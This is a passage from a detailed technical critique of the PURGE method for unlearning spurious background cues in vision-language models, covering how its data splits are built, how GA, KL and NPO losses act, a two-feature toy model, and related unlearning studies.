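The PURGE paper uses water as its example of a cue for boats, but Hosseini and colleagues found that other cues were strongest in several models. On COCO, the cue that helped recognition most was a dock for LLaVA-1.6 (18.7 points) and Qwen3.5-9B (15.7), an oar for Qwen2-VL (19.5), a buoy for Llama-3.2 (12.7) and fishing gear for GPT-4o-mini (27.0). These results cover only recognition, and PURGE's shorter list of candidates could give a different top cue. Still, an automatic search may not choose water.

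When the cue is water, the photograph of the rowing boat is in the YY cell and PURGE-M leaves it out. If the cue were a dock instead, the photograph would be in the YN cell, because it shows a boat and no dock, and it would enter the retain set with the whole lake in view. The forget set would consist of images of docks without boats, so the split could weaken the effect of docks while strengthening that of open water.

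PURGE-M also needs one cue to define both YN and NY, but the cue that most helps recognition may not be the one that most increases hallucination. The PURGE paper does not specify which effect determines the choice of cue, or which model's answers are used. It reports identical cell counts for all three vision-language models, so they probably share one cue per object, even though the SpurLens results differ between models.

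Picking the largest difference also favours cues whose difference is large by chance. To estimate this effect, Hosseini and colleagues ranked COCO images at random 16 times, kept the largest difference in "yes" answers, and averaged the result over 16 repetitions. This gave 8.4 points for LLaVA, against 16.0 for the cues that SpurLens chose, and 8.7 against 15.2 for Qwen2-VL. The chosen cues beat chance on average, but a large part of their measured effect could be noise. Choosing among nine candidates instead of 16 would reduce the problem but not remove it. A developer could reduce it further by choosing the cue on one batch of images and measuring its effect on another.

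### From scores to cells

SpurLens uses only the top and bottom images in each ranking, but PURGE-M must label every image it uses as with or without the cue. It does this with a threshold on the OWLv2 score, and the paper doesn't give the value. A low threshold would count a puddle beside a boat trailer as water, while a high one would let boats on poorly detected water into the retain set.

The checks on SpurLens don't resolve this. Human annotators agreed with the detector on 93% of the COCO images they examined, but they examined only the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked images for each cue, not the more difficult ones near a threshold. For PURGE, a different detector was run on the finished cells and confirmed the intended contents for 91% of YN and 92% of NY.

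COCO also often leaves some objects unlabelled, so Hosseini and colleagues dropped keyboards, dining tables and sports balls from their hallucination tests. They also dropped people because the category was too broad and too large. The PURGE pool covers all 80 categories, but the developers then selected from "eligible" ones that they don't list. If they kept dining tables, the forget set could include photographs of unlabelled tables, and training would suppress the correct answer.

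The PURGE paper excludes the other two cells, YY because it mixes evidence from the object and the cue, and NN because its "trivial negatives" offer little help in separating the two. But LLaVA gave the wrong answer on 55% of the NN images in the paper's diagnostic set, so they were not trivial for that model. They would also be the natural images to teach it to answer no when there is no boat and no water.

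### Set sizes and construction times

The developers built their sets from COCO's 2017 training images and kept the validation images for evaluation. They produced about 40,000 samples and, for each method, selected about 8,000 to retain and 8,000 to forget. The paper recommends 100 samples per class, which would total 8,000 across 80 classes, so each set probably has about 100 samples per object.

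The times below are for two H100 graphics processors.

| Construction | COCO | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| PURGE-D, masking | 4 h 20 min | 25 min |
| PURGE-D, inpainting | 5 h 39 min | 1 h 10 min |
| PURGE-H | 9 h 56 min | 1 h 45 min |
| PURGE-M | 16 h 55 min | 2 h 55 min |

PURGE-M takes nearly four times as long as masking because it has to search for cues and run a detector over the images. Even so, 17 hours is not long for splitting a large dataset without human labelling. It is odd that masking takes four hours, since it only multiplies pixels by a mask that COCO already supplies. The paper doesn't break down that time.

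The four-cell diagnostic set is harder to relate to the training data. It has 6,332 images, including 1,578 in YN and 1,455 in NY, while PURGE-M trains on about 8,000 samples of each kind. Reusing one photograph for several objects could explain part of the difference, since an empty street can be a forget example for both cars and buses. But the developers also drew 5,000 examples from each of the four cells for their quality check, so larger cells must exist, and the 6,332 images are presumably a subset of them.

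The paper doesn't explain how the developers chose the subset or whether it overlaps with the images used for unlearning. Both come from COCO's training split, so they may overlap. If they do, improvements on YN and NY partly measure how well the model fitted its training examples.

The answers on this set also look strange compared with the SpurLens results. Both studies tested Qwen3.5-9B and a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.6 on COCO, using nearly the same question. The table gives the share of "yes" answers before any unlearning.

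| Model and source | Object and cue | Object only | Cue only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, SpurLens | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, PURGE | 61% | 62% | 53% | 42% |
| LLaVA-1.6, SpurLens | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| LLaVA-1.6, PURGE | 60% | 52% | 68% | 55% |

The two studies chose their images differently. Hosseini and colleagues sampled only the extremes of each ranking and told the models to answer "Yes" or "No". These differences do not easily explain why Qwen3.5-9B says the object is present in 42% of the images that show neither object nor cue in the PURGE figures, but in 0.3% of such images in the other study. In the PURGE figures, the model is close to guessing. Faulty labels, a different prompt format or an error in reading the answers could all have contributed.

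The difference matters most for PURGE-H, because the model's answers determine which examples go into its forget set. With the SpurLens rates for LLaVA, the same 6,332 images would yield about 750 forget examples, instead of 3,340 with the PURGE figures. About 42% of the 750 would be false "yes" answers with the cue present, compared with 30% under the PURGE figures. Only 7% would be false "yes" answers with neither the object nor the cue present.

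### Why the rule does not carry over to Waterbirds

In COCO, the forget images for PURGE-M lack the object, so the correct answer is "no". Every Waterbirds image contains a bird, which the model must classify as a landbird or a waterbird. The two probabilities add up to one, so suppressing one answer promotes the other. Whether that helps depends on which groups go into the forget set and which label training suppresses for them.

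The PURGE paper tested this dataset with CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and added an output layer to the model for the two classes. It describes using the bird's class and background to build the sets but doesn't name the groups it retains or forgets. It specifies that each image keeps its original class label throughout training. The table uses the original training counts to show what would follow from three possible choices.

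| Retain set | Forget set | Label suppressed | What training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 waterbirds on land | 184 landbirds on water | landbird (true label) | Answering "waterbird" for every image |
| 56 waterbirds on land | 184 landbirds on water | waterbird (label the background suggests) | Right answers in both groups |
| All 240 conflicting images | All 4,555 aligned images | the true label of each image | Wrong answers on 95% of the training set |

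The first row copies PURGE-M's rule, with the waterbird as object and water as cue, and follows the statement about labels. This setup fails because the retain set encourages "waterbird" while the forget set discourages "landbird". The developers almost certainly did not use it, since they report a worst-group accuracy of 79.6% for PURGE-M, and a model that always answered "waterbird" would get every landbird wrong, giving a worst-group accuracy of zero.

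The second row is closer to what PURGE-M does on COCO, where it suppresses the answer the cue suggests. But the row doesn't match the statement that every image keeps its original label. It also lets a model get both groups right by using the reversed background rule, as the model could after deletion of the aligned images. That rule fits the third row even better, because it gives the desired answer on the conflicting images and the wrong one on the aligned images.

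PURGE-D has a different problem, because cutting the bird out of a water scene leaves an image for which neither class is correct. Ideally, the model would give both classes equal probability, or perhaps match the proportions in which they occur. Suppressing "waterbird" on such an image has no natural stopping point and can teach the model to treat water as evidence for a landbird. PURGE-H carries over more easily to a two-class task, at least for unedited photographs, because when one answer is wrong, the other is right. Its edited copies have the same problem as PURGE-D.

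Hosseini and colleagues avoided the problem by giving vision-language models a list of the birds that count as waterbirds and asking whether the image contained one. A landbird on water then belongs in the NY cell, and the right answer is no. When there was no waterbird, a water background raised the share of "yes" answers from 4% to 36% for the Qwen model, from 29% to 61% for Llama and from 0.2% to 23% for LLaVA. The question gives PURGE-M's rule a clear meaning, although Hosseini and colleagues caution that some errors may occur because the pasted birds look artificial.

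CLIP with a two-class output layer cannot answer such a question. The PURGE paper announces a public code release. Anyone reproducing its Waterbirds result should check the code to see which groups went into each set and which label the training suppressed.

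## How do unlearning losses turn the two sets into a change in the model?

Each split produces a list of examples, each with an image, a question and an answer. A loss turns that list into a single number, and training changes the model's weights in small steps that lower that number. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* tries three losses with each split: gradient ascent (GA), GA with a KL penalty, and negative preference optimization (NPO). All three come from work on making language models forget text. *EFUF* (2024), by its own account the first work to use unlearning on multimodal language models, had already used unlearning against hallucinated objects.

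### The three losses

Each loss adds a retain term to λ times a forget term, so λ sets the strength of forgetting.

| Loss | Retain term | Forget term |
|---|---|---|
| GA | mean of −log P(y_r) | λ × mean of log P(y_f) |
| KL | β × mean KL divergence of P from P0 | λ × mean of log P(y_f) |
| NPO | mean of −log P(y_r) | (2λ/β) × mean of log(1 + (P(y_f) / P0(y_f))^β) |

P is the probability of an answer under the current model, and P0 is its probability under the original model. The retain image has the answer y_r, and the forget image has the answer y_f. Each mean runs over its own set.

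The usual training loss, −log P(y_r), falls towards zero as P(y_r) approaches 1. The GA and KL losses use the opposite sign for the forget answer, y_f, so lowering the loss makes y_f less likely. KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. For a yes/no question where P and P0 are the two models' probabilities of "yes", it equals P log(P/P0) + (1 − P) log((1 − P)/(1 − P0)), which is zero when P = P0.

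In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) derived the NPO term from a method that trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. They kept only the rejected half and used the forget answer as the rejected answer.

The PURGE paper reports λ = 1 and β = 0.1. The same β has two unrelated effects. In the KL loss, a larger β keeps the model closer to the original on retain images. In NPO, it makes the push against a forget answer fade sooner.

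### Which answers each split raises and lowers

| Split | Raised on retain images | Lowered on forget images | Where the model learns to answer "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| PURGE-D | "yes" for the object on black | "yes" for the background with a hole | extra images without the object |
| PURGE-H | the model's correct answer, "yes" or "no" | the model's wrong answer, "yes" or "no" | retain images without the object |
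| PURGE-M | "yes" in YN | "yes" in NY | nowhere directly |

The second column applies to GA and NPO. The KL loss doesn't raise the probability of any answer on retain images, because it only penalizes drift from the original model.

PURGE-D adds a third term to its loss, which is γ times the mean of −log P("no") over the extra images, with γ = 1. The PURGE paper's reason for the term is that background-only images have no natural negative label, which is strange because "no" is the right answer for a lake without a boat. The paper also argues that PURGE-M doesn't need such a term, because all its forget images lack the object and suppressing "yes" on them already penalises false alarms. But PURGE-D's forget images also lack the object, so suppressing "yes" on them has the same effect.

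A better reason for the extra images is that without them, "no" would never be a target. Lowering the probability of "yes" doesn't guarantee that the model will answer "no", because it can produce any word. If the extra images are ordinary photographs, they also give the model a definite answer to learn for scenes without black edits.

### Why the KL version keeps old mistakes

Suppose the original model gives "yes" a probability of 30% for a boat on a trailer, so it fails to detect the boat. Under GA or NPO, the retain term falls as that probability rises, so training corrects the mistake. Under the KL loss, the penalty is zero at 30%. At 90%, the penalty would be 0.79, or 0.08 after multiplying by β, with no offsetting decrease in the loss.

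If the retain set for PURGE-M resembles the diagnostic images, it contains many such mistakes, because LLaVA recognised the object in only 52% of the images in the YN cell. Accuracy on those images rose to 70% after training with the KL loss, but no term in the written loss explains the rise. The code may include a term for correct answers that the formula omits.

The penalty is also weak at the reported setting. It has no effect on the first step, which is pure gradient ascent, because the two models start out identical. Later it does limit how far the model changes, but it has a tenth of the weight that Zhang and colleagues gave the same penalty in their tests. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, found KL penalties promising for protecting a language model's other abilities, so the penalty may work with a larger β.

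### How hard each loss pushes

The model's score for "yes", s, is the logarithm of the odds, so the probability of "yes" is P = 1/(1 + e^−s). The slope of log P with respect to s is 1 − P, and it sets how strongly GA pushes the score down. The slope is close to zero when the model gives "yes" a high probability and approaches one as that probability falls, so GA pushes hardest after the answer has already been unlearned.

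The gradient of log P equals 1/P times the gradient of P. Wang and colleagues instead blame the factor 1/P for excessive unlearning, because it grows as P shrinks. But for a yes/no score, the slope of P is P(1 − P), so the factor cancels and leaves 1 − P, which levels off at 1 as P shrinks. Zhang and colleagues show the effect of this steady push in logistic regression. Under suitable conditions, GA moves the model away from its starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves it only in proportion to the logarithm of that number.

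The NPO force follows from differentiating its forget term. Let r = P/P0 be the new probability of the forget answer divided by the old one. The gradient of (2/β) log(1 + r^β) is

(2/β) × β r^β / (1 + r^β) × gradient of log r.

P0 is fixed, so log r and log P have the same gradient. The NPO gradient is therefore the GA gradient times a weight of 2r^β/(1 + r^β). At the start, r = 1 and the weight is 1, so the two gradients are equal. The weight falls as r falls, but more slowly for smaller β. When the forget answer is a hundred times less likely than at the start (r = 0.01), the weight is about 0.02 for β = 1 but still 0.77 for the reported β = 0.1.

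The table shows this weight multiplied by 1 − P for a forget image on which the original model gave "yes" a probability of 80%. The last column shows the force from ordinary training on the answer "no", which is P.

| Probability of "yes" | r | GA and KL | NPO, β = 0.1 | NPO, β = 1 | Training on "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 40% | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
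| 8% | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 0.8% | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

With β = 0.1, the weight falls to one half only when the answer has become 3^10, or about 59,000, times less likely. With β = 1, it does so when the answer is three times less likely. Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO turns into GA as β approaches zero, and 0.1 is much of the way to that limit. They used 0.1 for the paired method from which NPO comes, but for NPO itself, their search on artificial data picked 1 in one setting and 10 in another. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) uses 0.9, which gives a weight of 0.03 at r = 0.01.

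PURGE's version of NPO is therefore gradient ascent (GA) with mild damping, so it is hard to explain why the two losses gave such different results. After PURGE-M, for instance, 20.4% of LLaVA's captions contained an imagined object with GA and 11.3% with NPO. Training long enough to make the forget answers extremely unlikely could produce such a gap. Otherwise the gap must have another source, such as chance, since the main results come from single runs.

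Another weakness of GA and NPO is that they start with less force on hallucinations than on images the model already gets right. PURGE-M's forget set can contain both, because it includes images that show the cue without the object, whether or not the model hallucinates. If the original probability of "yes" was 2%, both losses start with a force of 0.98, although the model was already right. If it was 98%, a confident hallucination, they start with 0.02. *Simplicity Prevails* (2024) criticises NPO's dependence on the original model and proposes a version whose weight doesn't use P0. PURGE-H avoids most of the problem by choosing forget images that the model gets wrong.

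### A model with two features

A very small model shows where these forces lead. It gets two inputs, each 1 for present and 0 for absent, and computes

score = w_o × object + w_z × cue + b.

The model outputs "yes" if the score is positive and "no" if it is negative. The weight w_z is the cue's effect on the score. Removing the shortcut means bringing w_z to zero.

Suppose ordinary training uses only PURGE-M's two cells, with "yes" for YN and "no" for NY. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the weights in such a case keep growing, but their proportions approach those of the maximum-margin solution. That solution consists of the smallest weights that give every "yes" example a score of at least 1 and every "no" example a score of at most −1.

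Here the two conditions are w_o + b ≥ 1 and w_z + b ≤ −1. For a small fixed b, the smallest weights that meet them are w_o = 1 − b and w_z = −1 − b. Their squares add up to 2 + 2b², which is lowest at b = 0, so the solution is w_o = 1, w_z = −1 and b = 0. Counting b as a weight, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) does by absorbing it into the features, gives the same solution.

The background cue now has a negative weight as large as the object's positive weight. A boat at sea (YY) scores 1 − 1 = 0 and a kitchen (NN) also scores 0, so both lie on the boundary between "yes" and "no". This happens because "boat" and "no water" always occur together in the remaining examples. Deleting the aligned Waterbirds images reverses the background rule for the same reason.

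Adding the other two cells with correct labels fixes this. NN requires b ≤ −1, so YN requires w_o ≥ 2. The smallest weights that meet all four conditions are w_o = 2, w_z = 0 and b = −1, so the cue has no effect.

Large image networks can also use the absence of a cue as evidence. *What is Missing?* (2026) describes a skin-lesion classifier trained on images in which only benign lesions had colourful patches. A standard correction discouraged the network from using visible patches. The network then did well on images without patches, but it still failed on malignant lesions when the researchers inserted patches, because it had learned to rely on their absence.

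### What the unlearning losses do to the small model

The theorem of Soudry and colleagues covers ordinary training, but the model is small enough to work out the results of the other losses directly. The table assumes equal weight on the two sets (λ = 1) and very long training. The first four rows use only YN and NY. Each row shows the proportions the weights approach and the resulting scores.

| Training | w_o | w_z | b | YY | YN | NY | NN |
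|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" on NY, or NPO with β = 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| NPO with β = 0.1 | 4 | −7 | −3 | −6 | 1 | −10 | −3 |
| GA | 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 0 | −3 | −1 |
| KL with β = 0.1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Correct labels in all four cells | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

With GA, the forget term lowers both w_z and b with a gradient close to 1. Lowering b also lowers the score for a boat on a trailer, which the retain term has to offset. The two terms balance when the retain term's gradient is one half, which happens when the model gives "yes" a probability of 50% on YN. The model also answers "no" for a photograph of a boat at sea. With NPO at β = 0.1, the model still gets YY wrong but gets YN right. With the KL loss, it ends up answering "no" for everything, because the penalty is too weak to keep up the score on YN.

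Studies of language models report similar conflicts. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) notes that the GA term tends to dominate even when training includes a retain term. The survey *SoK* (2025) lists several methods meant to reduce the conflict, including one that freezes the weights most important for retained abilities.

### How far the example carries over

The table describes the end of a very long process, but actual unlearning starts from a model that already works to some degree. For example, the starting model might have w_o = 2, w_z = 1 and b = −1. It recognises the object but also uses a shortcut. Its scores are 2 for YY, 1 for YN, 0 for NY and −1 for NN.

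Ordinary training with "yes" on YN and "no" on NY lowers w_z from 1 to zero. At that point, both cells with the object score about 1.4 and both cells without it about −1.3, so the shortcut is gone and every answer is right. If training continues, w_z becomes negative, but YY doesn't flip to "no". Its score settles near 1.3 while the score for YN keeps rising, so YY gets closer to the boundary only relative to the growing weights. Counting right answers wouldn't detect the change in w_z's sign, but comparing the probabilities with and without the cue would.

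GA also takes w_z through zero with all four cells classified correctly. But if training continues for about half as long again, the model's answer for YY changes to "no". In this model, training passes through the point where the shortcut is gone, and a loss that uses only YN and NY doesn't make it stop there.

*Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) explains that the final proportions don't depend on the starting weights, but that the gap to them shrinks only as 1/log t, where t is the number of steps. A short run can therefore stop far from those proportions. PURGE trains with small steps for five passes over about 16,000 examples, and LLaVA's cue effect was still positive after PURGE-M with NPO. This suggests that training stopped before the effect reversed, or that the small model leaves out something important.

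The example leaves out a lot. A large model has no single weight for water, and it can separate YN from NY using many features other than the chosen cue. PURGE also trains with AdamW, an optimiser that scales each weight's steps separately, while the theorem covers plain gradient descent. The example gives a reason to check for a reversed cue effect, but it can't predict how large that effect would be.

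### Which parts of the model change

A model such as LLaVA has three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of features, a small connector (or projector) converts them into a form the language model can use, and the language model produces the answer. PURGE freezes the vision encoder, so the features it produces, including those for water, stay the same.

In the language model, PURGE also freezes the original weights and adds LoRA adapters to the attention and feed-forward layers. These adapters are small trainable corrections, each the product of two thin matrices. PURGE uses adapters of rank 8, so the adapter for a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix has 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. For LLaVA and Qwen3-VL, PURGE can also train the connector. Qwen3.5 has no separate connector in this setup, so only its adapters change.

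The PURGE paper compares the two options for NPO. The table gives sentence-level CHAIR, the share of captions that mention at least one object not in the image.

| Model | Split | Before unlearning | Adapters only | Adapters and connector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | PURGE-D | 41.2% | 38.6% | 20.3% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | PURGE-H | 41.2% | 30.1% | 18.3% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | PURGE-M | 41.2% | 29.1% | 11.3% |
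| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | PURGE-D | 32.4% | 24.6% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | PURGE-H | 32.4% | 22.6% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | PURGE-M | 32.4% | 20.2% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | PURGE-M | 36.2% | 20.7% | – |

Training the connector helps in every comparison. For LLaVA with PURGE-M, training the adapters alone lowers the rate by 12.1 points, and training the connector as well lowers it by another 17.8. With PURGE-D, almost all of the improvement depends on the connector. On AMBER, another hallucination benchmark, the share of an image's objects that LLaVA mentioned rose from 61.0% to 66.8% with adapters alone and to 74.1% with the connector as well, so the lower rate doesn't seem to come from describing less of each image.

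The gain is smaller on MM-SpuBench, a multiple-choice test of misleading visual context. LLaVA's accuracy under PURGE-M rises from 59.7% to 64.2% with adapters and to 71.9% with both. Elsewhere, the paper gives 78.3% for what appears to be the same model, so the size of this gain is uncertain.

The paper concludes that adapting the connector between vision and language is important for removing shortcuts. In its comparison, training the connector lowers hallucination, but no run trains the connector alone, and training it also increases the number of weights that can be adjusted. All image information reaches the language model through the connector, so a change there could reduce false reports of boats by weakening the association between water and "boat", making boats easier to recognise or making water harder to detect.

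Obliviate, the method in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025), changes the opposite end of the model. It trains only the language model's last layer, which turns internal features into words and holds about 2% of the parameters. It also includes ordinary training on correct answers, because unlearning alone would damage the model's ability to produce text. Changing the last layer can affect how the model describes what it detects in the image, but can't affect what it detects.

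PURGE instead trains CLIP's whole vision encoder and the two-class output layer on Waterbirds, and freezes the text encoder. In that experiment, unlearning can change the visual features themselves, including those that represent the background.

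## When does a split remove useful information?

After unlearning with a good split, the model should recognise boats on water at least as well as before. A split can fail at this if the model needed the water to recognise some of those boats, if some boats ended up in the forget set, or if the two sets share features that training can't weaken for one set alone.

### Backgrounds that help

The background matters most when the object itself provides little evidence. Suppose half of all photographs of open water contain a boat, so the odds of a boat are 1 to 1 based on the water alone. A large, clear boat might multiply those odds by 1,000, and then the water hardly matters. A speck on the horizon might only triple them to 3 to 1, which still favours a boat. A model that ignores the water has to start from the odds of a boat in photographs of every kind. If those are 1 to 19, the speck raises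 them only to 3 to 19, and the model's best guess is that there is no boat. As in the earlier case for keeping spurious cues, the water helps only where boats and water appear together about as often as usual.

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured how much image classifiers depend on backgrounds. They sorted part of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into nine broad classes such as dog, insect and vehicle. Networks trained on backgrounds alone, with the objects covered, classified about 40% to 50% of the test images correctly, compared with 11% for random guessing.

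They then asked which images a network could not classify without the right background. They compared the network's prediction for each original photograph with its prediction for the same object pasted onto a random background. For about 35% of the photographs, the network classified the original correctly and the pasted version incorrectly.

That figure probably overstates the need for context, because a random background can mislead a network as well as fail to help it, and pasting leaves visual traces. The most accurate network trained on a larger version of the dataset scored 97.6% on the original images, 91.0% when objects were pasted onto another background from the same class, and 78.0% when they were pasted onto random backgrounds. About a third of the drop from 97.6% to 78.0% therefore occurred even when the background still suited the object.

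One of their experiments resembles a successful split. They trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, so that the background no longer predicted the class. The network was 17.3 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary network on new images of that kind, and only 15% accurate on backgrounds alone. But it was less accurate on the original photographs, because it could no longer rely on the background in cases where the background would have given the right answer.

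These classifiers had nine classes, and Xiao and colleagues did not separate the results by object size. In *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) point out that human vision relies on context especially when something hides the object or the viewpoint is unusual. They didn't measure this in their networks. Their first method for discouraging the use of context penalised a network for using the same image regions to recognise an object and its usual companion, such as a skateboard and a person. Recognition improved greatly for objects without their companion but sometimes got worse when both were present. The researchers suspect that the area around the companion also contains useful information about the object.

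Their second method still lets the network use context. In COCO-Stuff, a version of COCO with background labels, 2,209 images show skis with a person and only 29 show skis alone. For each of those 29, training updates only half of the network's features and holds the other half at a recent average. All other images train both halves, and the finished network uses both. Each of the 29 images also gets a weight of √(2,209/29), about 8.7.

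This compromise may not be reliable. *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2021) repeated the work, including tests on pairs of animal attributes that often occur together. Across 16 of these pairs, the second method raised the average score for an attribute without its companion from 21.0 to 22.6 in the original study, but the score fell from 21.1 to 20.8 in the repeat.

*How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) reports that object recognition declines steadily as semantic distance increases, presumably the distance in meaning between an object and its surroundings. Its controls place objects on black, white and random-noise backgrounds. Using all three, rather than only black as PURGE-D does, makes it easier to tell whether an effect comes from losing the usual scene or from the particular background that replaced it.

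PURGE-D also leaves out many of the images in which context would help most. In a 640 × 480 photograph, the size limit in its inpainting filters excludes objects smaller than about 68 × 68 pixels in area, and other filters exclude many partly hidden objects. Its retain images show objects without surroundings, so training on them doesn't encourage the model to combine a background with a faint object. PURGE-M has no size filter, but when water is the cue, it also leaves the image of the speck at sea out of training because that image belongs to the YY cell.

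### Objects left in the forget set

Suppressing "yes" is harmful if the object is still in the picture. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* reports a check for this using Grounding DINO, the independent detector also run on PURGE-M's four cells. The detector found no target object in 93.0% of PURGE-D's forget images and in only 80.1% of PURGE-H's edited copies, from which inpainting should have removed the object.

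The untreated model answered "yes" on 64.8% of a test set of such edited images, and the PURGE paper counts all of those answers as hallucinations. To see how faulty edits would affect that figure, suppose 20 of every 100 edited images still contain the object and the model detects it in 80% of them.

| | "Yes" | "No" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object still present | 16.0 | 4.0 | 20 |
| Object gone | 48.8 | 31.2 | 80 |
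| All edited images | 64.8 | 35.2 | 100 |

About a quarter of the supposed hallucinations (16 of 64.8) would then be correct detections. PURGE-H would put these images in the forget set and train the model not to report objects it can see. It would also put the 35.2 "no" answers in the retain set, where 4 (11%) would reinforce a failure to see an object. The 80% is an assumption. With the 60% that LLaVA scored on images with both object and cue, correct detections would make up 19% of the "yes" answers.

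Faulty edits also change what counts as a good score after unlearning. If a fifth of the images contain the object, a perfect model should answer "yes" on 20% of the images, and a lower rate would mean that a model had missed some real objects. The paper treats lower as better, and PURGE-H lowered the rate to 19.2% and PURGE-D to 15.8%.

The detector also makes mistakes. In the NN cell, it reported the object, the cue or both in 7.4% of the images. Suppose it falsely reports the object at that rate in correctly edited images and finds 97% of the objects that remain, as it did in PURGE-H's unedited photographs. Then about 14% of the edited images would still contain the object, and correct detections would make up about 17% of the "yes" answers. Smears and shadows from inpainting could cause more false alarms and lower this estimate, while small leftover objects that the detector misses would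 raise it.

The researchers also checked a random 10% of the data by eye and found no faults. This is hard to reconcile with the detector's results. Even if only 14% of the edited images contained the object, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 100 would be less than one in a million. Either almost all the detector's reports were false alarms, or the researchers overlooked many objects. They had a stake in the result and already knew the labels when they checked the images. Outsiders who didn't know the labels could settle the question by looking at a few hundred images that the detector flagged.

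### Retained images that resemble the forget set

Even with correct labels, unlearning can remove useful information if the retain and forget sets have too much in common. *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the retain set into an adjacent part, closely related to the forget set, and a remote part containing the rest. In its main example, a network sorts CIFAR-100 images into the dataset's 20 broad groups. The forget set contains aquarium fish, the adjacent set the other four kinds of fish, and the remote set the other 95 classes.

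They ran similar tests on three other datasets. In Tiny-ImageNet, the forget set was dogs and the adjacent set was other mammals. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the network classified people by gender and whether they were smiling. The forget set was one subgroup of unsmiling women, defined by age and the absence of glasses, and the adjacent set was the other unsmiling women.

ToxiGen contains toxic and harmless sentences about different groups of people. Cheng and colleagues deliberately trained a language model to label every sentence about LGBTQ people as normal. They then made the model unlearn the toxic sentences with this false label and used the harmless sentences about the same people as the adjacent set.

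The table shows test accuracy before unlearning, after DELETE (an existing method), and after the two-stage method that Cheng and colleagues propose. Lower accuracy on the forget set means more forgetting.

| Dataset | Model | Forget | Adjacent | Remote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Original | 90.0% | 80.0% | 85.3% |
| | DELETE | 0.7% | 2.8% | 82.1% |
| | Two-stage | 2.3% | 78.2% | 81.1% |
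| Tiny-ImageNet | Original | 89.4% | 95.0% | 93.3% |
| | DELETE | 0.0% | 37.3% | 89.6% |
| | Two-stage | 3.1% | 91.3% | 88.9% |
| CelebA | Original | 81.4% | 89.9% | 90.8% |
| | DELETE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.0% |
| | Two-stage | 25.5% | 75.1% | 92.4% |
| ToxiGen | Original | 78.1% | 95.5% | 85.6% |
| | DELETE | 39.5% | 64.6% | 75.7% |
| | Two-stage | 14.3% | 85.9% | 85.2% |

On CIFAR-100, DELETE almost eliminated the model's ability to recognise the other fish. A single accuracy figure for the whole retain set would not have shown this, because the average across the 99 retained classes, weighted equally, fell only from 85.1% to 78.9%.

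Part of this collapse occurs because Cheng and colleagues define forgetting as the lowest possible accuracy on the forget set. The network must therefore stop calling an aquarium fish a fish, although that is the right answer. A network that had never seen aquarium fish would probably still call many of them fish. Backgrounds are more like the ToxiGen case, where the suppressed answer is false but would be true for closely related examples. For example, "yes" is false for an empty lake but true for the same lake with a boat on it.

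Their two-stage method works as follows:

1. Raise the loss on the forget set while keeping the loss on the remote set at its original value. An adjustable multiplier strengthens the second requirement whenever the remote loss gets too high. This stage leaves out the adjacent set, because its gradients would conflict with those of the forget set.
2. Find the change in weights that would most reduce the loss on the adjacent set. Remove the parts of it that would change the forget or remote loss, and take a small step in the remaining direction.

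The second stage can undo some of the forgetting even if the average forget loss stays the same. Suppose two forget images each have a loss of 5, so the network gets both wrong. If the losses become 0.1 and 9.9, the average is still 5, but the network now gets the first image right. Cheng and colleagues therefore also limit changes in the distribution of losses. They sort the losses before and after, pair them in order, and take the square root of the average squared difference, which is 4.9 in this example. Without this limit, accuracy on the forgotten fish rose to 14.3% on test images, but accuracy on the other fish, the adjacent set, was also higher, at 87.0% instead of 78.2%.

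For PURGE-M, the natural adjacent set is the YY cell. A boat at sea, for example, shares its background with the forget set and its correct answer with the retain set. Nothing in training directly protects the model's answers on these images, but LLaVA's accuracy on them rose from 60% to 83% after PURGE-M with NPO. The collapse on CIFAR-100 is therefore a reason to test adjacent sets, though accuracy on them does not always fall.

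Choi and Na (2025), in *Distribution-Level Feature Distancing for Machine Unlearning*, attribute this kind of damage to what they call correlation collapse. They studied requests to delete particular people from face classifiers. Hair length and facial structure help a model both identify a person and predict gender, so a method that makes the model worse at identifying people can also make it worse at predicting gender. On a two-class gender task, plain gradient ascent reduced test accuracy from 90% to 17%, while a model retrained without the deleted people reached 85%.

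But a classifier that had merely lost its useful features would score about 50% on a balanced two-class test. This one scored 17%, so reversing every answer would give 83%. Much of the information was probably still in the model, but its link to the labels was reversed. So a sharp drop in accuracy doesn't by itself show that unlearning has erased a feature. The result resembles the reversed cue effect in the small model of the previous section.

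### Deleting mostly one group

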